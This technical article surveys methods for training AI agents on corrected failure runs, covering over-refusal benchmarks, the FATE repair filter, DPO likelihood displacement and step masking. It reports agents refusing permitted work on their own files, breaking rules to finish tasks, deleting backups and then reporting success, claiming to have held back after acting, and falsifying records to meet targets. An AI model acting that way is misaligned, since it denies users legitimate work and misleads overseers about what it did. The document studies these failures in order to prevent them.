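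AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, also contains benign variants. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) therefore counts refusals as successes on harmful tasks and errors on benign ones. A refusal can still include useful help. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a user wants unauthorised access to someone else's account, and the chosen repair is to decline the request but explain how to recover and protect one's own account.

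Refusing a task that can be done safely is a failure, even if the refusal sounds responsible. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own workspace files for untrusted code and refused to modify them, which stopped all progress. Asif and colleagues measure such behaviour with *safe twins*, permitted tasks that closely match the adversarial ones. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of adversarial runs and completed 74% of the twins, while Llama-3.3-70B acted unsafely in 7% and completed 98%.

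For tasks that need approval, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for asking and then for following the answer. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{I}[\,c = 1 \text{ and } d = y\,],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent asked, $y$ is 1 if the user said yes, and $d$ is 1 if the agent took the action. The simulated user answers at random, so an agent can't earn the reward by assuming consent, as B does. On ordinary requests, the agent earns the reward only if it doesn't ask, which discourages needless questions.

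The rules in force determine which tasks need approval. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that normally require an agent to ask for confirmation before deleting any files. On a server with those instructions, even D would have to ask before deleting the cache.

Tasks that cannot be completed safely are the hardest to correct, because the right behaviour looks like failure. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can fully meet its goal only by breaking a rule that nobody is available to lift. The best an agent can do within the rules is finish part of the work, stop and report. On average, 12 open models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document, and in 43.6% when the software also told them to keep going until the task was done. In 98.3% of the violations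 under that instruction, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used one of the work tools. A developer who rewards only completed tasks could well strengthen the tendency to break rules.

The agent's report to the user should be part of the correction. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version where the agent should act and one where it should decline or ask. An agent has to get both versions right to score, so one that always refuses scores 0. The best model scored 59.5%. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they did so without saying it, which leaves the user unaware of the problem. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have held back.

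Before accepting a correction in which the agent stops, a developer should check that the task was blocked. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes tasks impossible by removing the tools they need. Reviewers confirmed that just over 94% of a sample of these tasks were impossible, so an agent might have been able to complete the rest. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) guards against a related mistake by pairing each risky coding task with a benign version. If an agent can't complete the benign version, its harmless behaviour on the risky one may only reflect a lack of skill.

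### How FATE chooses a repair

Yin and colleagues build task preservation into how FATE chooses training targets. The model attempts a set of development tasks and writes eight repairs for each failure. When software can execute the task, FATE replays each repair from the start, and a verifier scores the result.

Each repair $a'$ of a failure $f$ receives four scores between 0 and 1, and higher is always better. They measure security ($z_{\text{sec}}$), usefulness ($z_{\text{util}}$), the avoidance of unnecessary refusal ($z_{\text{or}}$) and valid tool use ($z_{\text{ctrl}}$). If $\mathcal{C}(f)$ is the set of candidates, the filter keeps

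$$\mathcal{F}(f) = \{a' \in \mathcal{C}(f) : z_{\text{util}} \geq \kappa_{\text{util}},\; z_{\text{or}} \geq \kappa_{\text{or}},\; z_{\text{ctrl}} \geq \kappa_{\text{ctrl}}\}.$$

The thresholds and the weights used later depend on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Lowest usefulness | Lowest over-refusal score | Lowest tool-use score | Weights: security / usefulness / over-refusal / tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
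| Benign | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.20 |
| Legitimate but under attack | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.20 |
| Harmful request | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.15 |

FATE next removes every repair that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. The survivors form the *Pareto front*, and each gets a selection score

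$$r(a') = \sum_{m} w_m z_m(a') - \lambda \max_m \, w_m\big(1 - z_m(a')\big).$$

The sum is a weighted average of the four scores, and the last term subtracts the largest weighted shortfall, so a high score on one measure can't make up for a very low score on another. FATE either takes the top-scoring repairs or samples repairs in proportion to $q(a')\,e^{\beta r(a')}$, where $q(a')$ is how likely the model was to propose the repair.

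The model first learns to imitate the selected repairs. It then writes new repairs in groups of eight during a reinforcement-learning stage, and training makes the ones that score above their group's average more likely. The updated model fails in new ways, so the process repeats, usually for two rounds.

### Three repairs of the disk-space run

Suppose the model proposes A, D and a more cautious version of D that deletes only old cache files and frees 30 GB. A's scores below are the ones Yin and colleagues give an agent that needlessly refused a calendar task. The other scores are invented, and $\lambda$ is 1.

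| Repair | Security | Usefulness | Over-refusal | Tool use | Selection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (refuses) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Removed by the filter |
| D | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.920 |
| Cautious D | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.805 |

A safety-only ranking would put A first because it has the highest security score, but A fails two of the thresholds for a benign task. One version of D is more useful and the other is safer, so neither dominates. D's weighted average is 0.96, and it loses 0.04 for its only shortfall, which is on security. The cautious version averages 0.8925 and loses another 0.0875 for its lower usefulness.

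D scores higher here, but how often FATE would select it depends on $\beta$. If the model generates both versions equally often, sampling picks D 53% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 76% when it is 10. The paper gives no value for $\beta$ or $\lambda$.

The filter has no security threshold, which seems a serious gap. A repair that deletes the backups could pass if the verifier found nothing wrong with its tool calls. D would dominate this repair, but the cautious version would not, because the cautious version is less useful. If the model had not proposed D, the harmful repair would stay on the front and sampling could select it. The tool-use score gives some protection. The failed run in the previous section's travel-note example scored 0.40, well below the threshold of 0.70.

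FATE also has no category for tasks that need approval or have no safe route. Its repair prompt includes the instruction to "refuse only when the user request is harmful". If the rules allow the agent to free only 25 GB, an honest partial result may fall below the usefulness threshold, leaving either no training target or one that breaks the rules. A developer could avoid this by dividing what a repair achieves by the most that any permitted run could achieve, so that freeing 25 GB would score 1. In the approval case, asking the owner should also score 1, since it is the best permitted next step.

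### What the constraint did in training

After two rounds, FATE improved Qwen3-8B on both safety and usefulness. The results below come from held-out tasks and are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | 0.812 | 0.540 |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 0.132 | 0.392 |
| AgentDojo: unnecessary refusals | 0.104 | 0.082 |
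| AgentHarm: compliance with harmful requests | 0.719 | 0.125 |
| AgentHarm: valid refusals | 0.156 | 0.812 |

The model also completed more benign tasks, 83.6% instead of 74.2%, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Larger models did better. Qwen3-32B had an attack success rate of 38.4% and a task success rate of 56.6%.

FATE cuts attack success by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% compared with the untrained model, though the paper's abstract describes the comparison as being with "strong baselines". The best competing defence, a tool filter, also reduced attack success, to 0.552. FATE had a clearer advantage in usefulness, scoring 0.392 against 0.312 for the tool filter and 0.348 for a detector of planted instructions.

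To see which parts of the method matter, Yin and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time.

| Version | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance | Valid refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full FATE | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 | 0.812 |
| Without the over-refusal objective | 0.558 | 0.302 | 0.156 | 0.734 |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 0.552 | 0.286 | 0.141 | 0.703 |
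| Without the Pareto front | 0.586 | 0.332 | 0.203 | 0.719 |
| Without scoring the repairs | 0.621 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.625 |
| Without the reinforcement-learning stage | 0.572 | 0.361 | 0.172 | 0.750 |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 0.568 | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.734 |

Choosing repairs for security alone lowered task success by more than ten points and did not improve safety. Dropping the over-refusal objective reduced task success by nine points. The differences in harmful compliance between the top three rows are less reliable. Nearly all the AgentHarm figures are multiples of 1/64, so 0.125 and 0.141 probably differ by a single task.

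FATE prompts for a corrected run that preserves the legitimate task, but none of its four scores measures the size of an edit. A repair that rewrites every step can therefore score as well as one that changes a single word. FATE provides evidence that training on good repairs works better than training on bad ones, but it doesn't show whether small repairs work better than large ones.

### When safety and usefulness conflict

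By setting the thresholds and weights, the developer decides how much risk to accept for a given amount of work. Yin and colleagues tested several settings.

| Setting | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights favour security | 0.526 | 0.334 | 0.109 |
| Default | 0.540 | 0.392 | 0.125 |
| Weights favour usefulness | 0.578 | 0.438 | 0.172 |
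| Strict thresholds | 0.518 | 0.334 | 0.109 |
| Loose thresholds | 0.586 | 0.421 | 0.203 |

With usefulness-heavy instead of security-heavy weights, the agent completed about ten more of every 100 attacked tasks, but about five more attacks succeeded. Ignoring harmful requests, this is worthwhile only if a successful attack does less than twice as much harm as a completed task does good. That might be true for an agent that sorts calendar invitations, but it is unlikely for one that sends payments.

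Strict thresholds lowered task success even though they require each repair to be more useful. The paper suggests that they leave too little variety among the training targets. The failures that remain in the training data may also come from easier tasks, since hard tasks are less likely to produce a repair that passes.

OpenAI handles the same conflict by multiplying the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained chat models with the reward

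$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the company's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. With security as $s$ and usefulness as $h$, D scores 0.80, its cautious version 0.675 and A 0.095. A fully unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, which FATE's weighted sum does not guarantee. Helpfulness here includes clear reasons and constructive alternatives, so a good report on a blocked task could also earn a high reward. But a mild violation can still win if it is useful enough. An answer with $s = 0.7$ and $h = 1$ beats a perfectly safe one with $h = 0.6$.

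For deletions, payments and other irreversible actions, setting a minimum security score seems better than using either formula. The developer can then choose the most useful repair that meets the minimum. With a minimum of 0.85, that would be the cautious version of D, and the user would get 30 GB and an explanation.

Any such minimum depends on accurate security scores. In *StepGuard*'s analysis of false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% were cases where an agent met something suspicious and handled it safely. A verifier that makes these errors would mark D down for deleting files. It would also mark down the good repair in the travel-note example because it reopens the malicious email. Before raising a security threshold, developers should therefore check how the verifier scores permitted runs that use the same tools.

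## How training on correction pairs changes a model

A correction pair that passes these tests can have very different effects depending on how a developer trains on it. The developer can train the model to imitate the corrected step, train it to prefer that step to the original, or keep the bad step in the history and train only on the steps around it.

Imitation uses only the corrected step. Suppose the thought at step 2 of correction C has 40 unchanged words, followed by the command "rm -r /build-cache". If each word is one token, the loss has 43 terms, and only the last one concerns the directory. The other 42 mostly teach the model to repeat what it would have written anyway. The loss has no term for /backup, whose probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1.

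### The DPO loss

Training on both steps usually means direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older method that trains a separate model to give each response a reward $r$. The older method then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s, a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

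where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

with $Z(s)$ making the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

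A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, says that people prefer $a^{+}$ to $a^{-}$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(s,a^{+}) - r(s,a^{-})\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The term with $Z(s)$ is the same for both actions, so it drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+} \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^{-} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-} \mid s)}\right]\right).$$

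A similar cancellation makes small edits attractive. If both steps begin with the same tokens $u$ and then continue differently, with $v^{+}$ and $v^{-}$, their log-probabilities are

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^{\pm} \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(v^{\pm} \mid s, u).$$

The first term is the same for both sequences, so it cancels out of the loss. The reference model's first term cancels too. In the pair for C, all 42 shared tokens cancel, leaving only the choice between /backup and /build-cache.

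Tokens after the first difference don't cancel, even if they are the same words, because they follow different text. In correction B, the deletion command matches the original exactly but comes after the false claim of approval, so the loss rewards making that command more likely after the claim than after the original thought.

### One loss, two very different agents

DPO depends only on how two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the model gives `/backup` a probability of 0.70 after `rm -r`, `/build-cache` 0.20, and `/`, which stands for the whole machine, 0.10. The table shows two ways training could change these probabilities, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

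| | Before | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /backup | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| /build-cache | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| / | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Ratio of /build-cache to /backup | 0.29 | 2 | 2 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Imitation loss | 1.609 | 0.511 | 2.303 |

In both outcomes the ratio rises sevenfold, so the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.601. But in the bad outcome the safe choice is half as likely as before, and the agent will usually try to delete everything. The imitation loss rises in that case because it depends on the probability of /build-cache itself.

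The gap follows from the derivation, because a pair fixes only the difference between the rewards of its two actions and does not constrain the reward of any other action. Under the bad outcome, the reward implied by the trained model, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is highest for the most destructive command, at 0.21 for "/", compared with −0.07 for /build-cache and −0.26 for /backup.

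Training also tends to keep increasing the ratio, because at this $\beta$ the loss falls to 0.1 only after the ratio has risen by a factor of about six billion.

### Training on No and getting Yes

Training on preference pairs can lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

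In one simple experiment, researchers used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

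A second experiment is closer to safety training. The researchers took models that already refused most harmful prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt, and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and another model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, even though refusal was the training's only goal.

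A model scores each candidate for the next word by multiplying a vector $h$, which summarises the text so far, by that word's vector. Changing $h$ therefore affects every score, so DPO can't raise the safe word's score and lower the unsafe word's independently, which would guarantee that the safe word gained. For a pair that differs in one word, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the safe word's vector minus the unsafe word's. If those vectors are similar, the safe word gains little, while a third word whose vector points in that direction can gain a lot.

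The disk-space numbers fit this mechanism. If the word vectors are fixed at (1, −1) for /backup, (1, 0) for /build-cache and (0, 1.46) for "/", training moves $h$ in the direction (0, 1). This lowers the score of /backup, leaves that of /build-cache unchanged and raises that of "/". By the time the ratio of /build-cache to /backup has risen sevenfold, the probabilities are 0.05 for /backup, 0.10 for /build-cache and 0.85 for "/". The probability of /build-cache first climbs to about 0.24 and then declines, so a developer who checked early would have seen an improvement.

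### Is a small edit the problem?

Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance. That would be bad news for minimal corrections. Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training on groups of 512 pairs with different edit distances, and found that distance did not predict which groups lost probability. A measure based on the model's internal vectors did:

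$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^{+}, S^{-} \rangle - \lVert S^{+} \rVert^2.$$

$S^{+}$ is the sum of the vectors $h$ at every position of the preferred response, and $S^{-}$ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and groups of pairs with higher scores lost more probability. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

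This result doesn't rule out the risk for one-word corrections, though, because the edit-distance test used datasets of ordinary chat responses, where few pairs are likely to differ by a single word. The score is also uninformative for such pairs. If two commands differ only in their last token, the vectors before it are the same in both, so $S^{+} = S^{-}$ and the score is exactly 0, whichever directory replaces /backup. For those pairs, the risk depends on the word vectors, as in the example above.

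D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) report more favorable evidence for small revisions in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They argue that two answers written separately differ in many irrelevant ways, and that a model will pick up any of those differences in preference training. So they had GPT-4-turbo revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible, a method they call CLAIR. For comparison, they had GPT-4-turbo write fresh answers to the same 32,000 prompts. These answers still came from the stronger model but didn't closely match Llama's. A third dataset used pairs of Llama answers ranked by GPT-4-turbo.

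The table shows the change in score on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero is a loss that the researchers designed to raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's.

| Preferred answer | DPO | APO-zero | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal revision of the model's own answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |
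| Better of two answers by the model | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
| Fresh answer by the stronger model | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |

Minimal revisions gave the best result in the study, but only with APO-zero. With DPO they barely helped, although that combination gained 5.05 points on a later version of the test. They also offered no advantage for imitation, which makes sense because imitation doesn't use the contrast that a minimal revision provides. Fresh answers worked better there, including on the later version, where they gained 5.05 points and minimal revisions gained 2.70. The first two imitation results have the same average, spread and maximum, so one of them may be a copying error.

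The revisions were not small edits, differing from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, compared with 1,607 for the fresh answers. Revised and fresh answers may also differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of edit size.

### Protecting the safe choice

Several changes to the loss can penalise the bad outcome. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a term that applies only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was in the reference model:

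$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^{+} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+} \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^{-} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{-} \mid s)} - \lambda \max\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{+} \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^{+} \mid s)}\right)\right]\right).$$

According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a language model, this helps most when the edit distance between the two responses is small. A simpler option is to add some of the imitation loss to DPO. Razin and colleagues found that this also prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

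Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push against the rejected response once it is already unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha[p^{-} - \tau]\big),$$

where $p^{-}$ is the average probability per token of the rejected response (a geometric mean), $\tau$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 50. On a small model trained with chat data, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 while widening their lead over rejected ones by 14.45. A drop of 11.9 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. With the gate, preferred responses gained 1.2 and the lead still widened by 8.5.

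A developer can also add a second pair in which /build-cache is the better action and "/" the worse one. The next table applies each method to the three directories, using illustrative weights for DPO-Positive and the imitation loss.

| Loss | Before | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| APO-zero | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.048 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.693 | 0.601 | 0.772 |
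| DPO plus half the imitation loss | 1.498 | 0.856 | 1.752 |
| DPO with the gate, for the directory alone | 0.693 | 0.601 | 0.718 |
| DPO averaged over both pairs | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.723 |

All the methods except plain DPO and APO-zero assign a higher loss to the bad outcome than to the starting point. APO-zero hardly differs from DPO here because a one-word change at $\beta = 0.1$ is too small to activate its safeguards.

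The gate works in the table only because $p^{-}$ there covers just the directory. If $p^{-}$ covers the whole 43-word step and the other words are nearly certain, $p^{-}$ is still 0.93 when the probability of /backup has fallen to 0.05, so the gate stays open. The second pair protects only against a danger that somebody thought of. Adding part of the imitation loss therefore seems the best default, since it needs no list of dangerous alternatives.

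In tests on tool use, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) reports that removing the imitation term during preference training lowered the accuracy of two small models by 14 to 18 points. Removing the earlier round of imitation training reduced accuracy to zero, because the models no longer produced tool calls that the software could read. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) also used an imitation term, with pairs of shortened and original agent runs, but training on one of its sets of pairs still diverged.

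The loss can also improve while behaviour stays the same. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes such a case in a Portuguese-language model. DPO taught the model to rank refusals above compliance almost perfectly on its training pairs, but when it wrote freely it still refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. How a model ranks two finished texts is weak evidence of which one it will start to write. Developers should therefore test the trained agent by letting it act on new tasks, and track the probabilities of the corrected action and of a few dangerous actions that appear in no pair.

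### Training on the edited words alone

Restricting the loss to the words that changed can make imitation as focused as DPO. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for instructions about how a model should reason, such as reasoning in Chinese but answering in English. An editor finds the first place where the model breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from there, and the editor edits again if necessary.

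The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B on the resulting texts in two ways. Before training, the model followed the instructions 13% of the time. Training it to imitate the full text raised this to 40.3%, while restricting the loss to the edited tokens raised it to 87%. For kinds of instruction that were not in the training data, the model followed them 5% of the time after full imitation and 68.4% after training with the restricted loss. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 61% to 57% with the restricted loss and did not change with full imitation.

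Both versions used the same texts, so the difference must come from the loss. Full imitation spreads the loss over thousands of tokens the model had written itself, including those that reflect the habits behind its mistakes. The restricted version also penalized drift from the original model between edits, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of restricting the loss. The researchers left a comparison with DPO to future work.

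For C, this method would train on "/build-cache" alone, so the changed word would get all the weight instead of 1/43 of it. Unlike DPO, it can't reduce its loss by making "/build-cache" less likely. It is less suited to D, where the agent has to open a file before acting, because one or two words can't add a new tool call.

### Keeping the mistake but not training on it

When nobody has written a correction, a developer can still use the good parts of a failed run. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a study from the software company JetBrains, give each step a weight $w_t$ and minimise

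$$-\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Claude 4 Sonnet labels each step of every failed run. Harmful steps get a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. A harmful step stays in the history, so the model being trained still learns from the steps that follow it. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, an article about the same work, says this lets the model learn to recover from the mistake, which it could not do if the developer cut the run off there.

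They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that Lauffer and colleagues used.

| Training data | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| The same 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
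| The same 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

With masking, adding the failed runs improved the model slightly instead of hurting it. The gain over training on successful runs alone is 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). But scores can vary by about 1.1 points between trainings that are identical except for the random seed, so the result needs repeating. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of more than two points from a similar method that finds bad steps by searching for error messages.

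The labelling is a weak point for safety. On 444 steps that people had labelled by hand, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones. Missing a clumsy edit to a program does limited damage, but if the critic missed a deletion of backups, the deletion would stay in the training data as an example to imitate. No error message would reveal it, because the command worked.

If a developer masks step 2 of the disk-space run, the model still trains on step 4, where the agent reports success after destroying the backups. The developer also needs to mask step 4 or replace it with an honest report. Masking stops training from making the deletion more likely, but nothing in the loss makes it less likely or teaches the model an alternative.

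### Results from agent safety

Training models to imitate corrected steps has produced some of the largest reported gains. In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method they called AutoSafe in a 2025 preprint. A language model invents user instructions for a given set of tools, and an agent carries them out in a simulated environment until an evaluator marks an action as unsafe. Another model explains what was wrong, and the agent tries again until the evaluator accepts its action. Training then uses the original history and the accepted action, without the unsafe attempt or the explanation.

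After training, the share of safe actions on 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu rose from 20% to 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32% to 74% for Qwen2.5-7B. Human reviewers also found that the agents completed more tasks, and Llama's completion rate rose from 40% to 92%. In one example, a user with a slow computer asked the agent to clear old cache files. The original model immediately ran a forced deletion that included a path under /important_files. The trained model first listed two temporary directories to see what was safe to delete, much as the agent in D reads the rules first.

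GPT-4o accepted the training actions and graded the main tests, so the agents may partly have learned to produce actions that GPT-4o rates highly. A second model gave similar grades, and improvements were also large when measured with a program that detects dangerous commands. The study compares its method with safety prompts and self-checks, but not with DPO or with corrections of different sizes.

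*SafeBranch*, which trains household agents on pairs of actions from the same moment, compares training methods. The table shows how often the agents completed tasks safely.

| Training | Standard tasks | Distracting objects added | Different target objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Imitation | 21.9% | 34.7% | 43.4% |
| DPO on whole runs | 0% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Preference between two actions at one step | 28.1% | 35.5% | 46.9% |

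*SafeBranch* illustrates the differences with a task in which the agent has to wipe a dirty plate before putting a peach on it. After imitation training, the agent wiped the plate but then placed the peach over and over. After DPO on whole runs, it skipped the wiping. Restricting the pairs to runs that had both completed the task did not help. This is good evidence for comparing actions at a single step instead of whole runs. The advantage of single-step comparison over imitation is much less certain, since the percentages for the standard tasks correspond to nine and seven successes out of 32.

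A small pilot shows how training on correction pairs can go wrong. In *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, Uyar tested whether correcting the first seriously unsafe step would stop a seven-billion-parameter model from cheating to meet performance targets. The pilot used ODCV-Bench, where an agent can reach its target by falsifying records or tricking a validation program. The training scenarios produced 384 runs, but only 36 contained a seriously unsafe step. Uyar used templates to turn these into 72 pairs, which came from only nine scenarios.

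| Training | Severe violations in 48 test runs | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 6 |
| DPO | 6 | 0 |
| Imitation of the corrected step | 9 | 0 |

Both methods seem to have made the agent worse, but the numbers are too small to be sure, especially as the 48 runs repeat only eight scenarios. None of the runs counted as refusals. In a sample run, the trained agent listed the validation program's file instead of running the program as the original agent had, which is harmless but achieves nothing. Corrections from a few templates may well teach an agent to produce steps like this.

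Uyar concludes that an agent's own failures can't provide much training data until the agent is capable enough to misbehave in many different ways. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing hundreds of situations, which is probably one reason for their better results.

### The missing test of edit size

No published study seems to have varied the size of a correction in agent safety training while keeping everything else the same. *CausalFlow* did not train on its pairs, and FATE does not measure how much its repairs change. *SafeBranch* compares single-step pairs with whole-run pairs, but the two kinds also contain different data. Yakovleva and colleagues vary how many tokens the loss covers, not how much the editor changes.

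Such an experiment would need a short and a long correction for every failure, written by the same model from the same history. Both would have to take the same actions and succeed on replay. D could be compared with a version that has identical actions but completely reworded thoughts. Comparing it with C would be less fair, because D also teaches the agent to read the rules, which could explain any difference in the results. Developers could then train two copies of the agent with the same loss, one on each set of corrections, and test them on new tasks. Ideally, they would do this once with DPO and once with imitation, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that close revisions helped only in preference training.

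Most of the effort would go into finding enough failures. At the rate in Uyar's pilot, collecting 1,000 unsafe steps would take about 10,700 runs, and many of those steps would come from the same few scenarios.

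## Which rule a model learns from a correction

A correction can succeed on replay and still leave the model with the wrong rule, because a single example fits many rules. In correction C, the agent deletes /build-cache instead of /backup. A model can fit this training pair perfectly by learning "delete only what the rules allow", but also by learning "avoid directories called backup", "prefer caches" or "delete the smaller directory".

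To tell the rules apart, a developer needs servers on which the rules give different results. The table adds two servers to the original. One swaps the sizes, so the cache takes up 120 GB and the backups 55 GB. The other has the same listing as the original, but its RETENTION.txt protects caches and lets anyone delete backups.

| Rule the model might learn | Original server | Sizes swapped | Retention rules reversed |
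| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid directories called backup | Deletes the cache | Deletes the cache | Deletes the cache (wrong) |
| Prefer caches | Deletes the cache | Deletes the cache | Deletes the cache (wrong) |
| Delete the smaller directory | Deletes the cache | Deletes the backups (wrong) | Deletes the cache (wrong) |
| Delete only what the rules allow | Deletes the cache | Deletes the cache | Deletes the backups |

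All three shortcuts fail on the server with reversed rules. "Avoid directories called backup" and "prefer caches" give the same result on every server in the table, so telling them apart would require another server, such as one with no cache.

On the reversed server, C's action is wrong. D's reading step reveals the change, but an agent trained on D may not act on what it reads. It could instead learn the rule "open the file, then delete the cache", which also fits the record of D. Training therefore needs at least one more example, in which the agent reads different rules and deletes something else.

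### Examples that fit two motives

When several rules fit the training data, earlier training can decide which one the model follows. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fictional dispatcher that assigns ships to trade routes. The models first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who either maximise profit or follow a seven-clause charter, and then on 8,192 example decisions in which profit and the charter favoured the same choice.

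The two models were trained on identical examples but different documents. In test cases where profit and the charter conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions in which the two motives conflicted and the answer went against the model's earlier documents. Charter choices in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit choices in the second fell from 92% to 46%. So a few examples that separate two rules can affect what a model learns more than thousands that fit both. For the same reason, a handful of bad corrections could determine what the model learns if they fall in the cases where the rules disagree.

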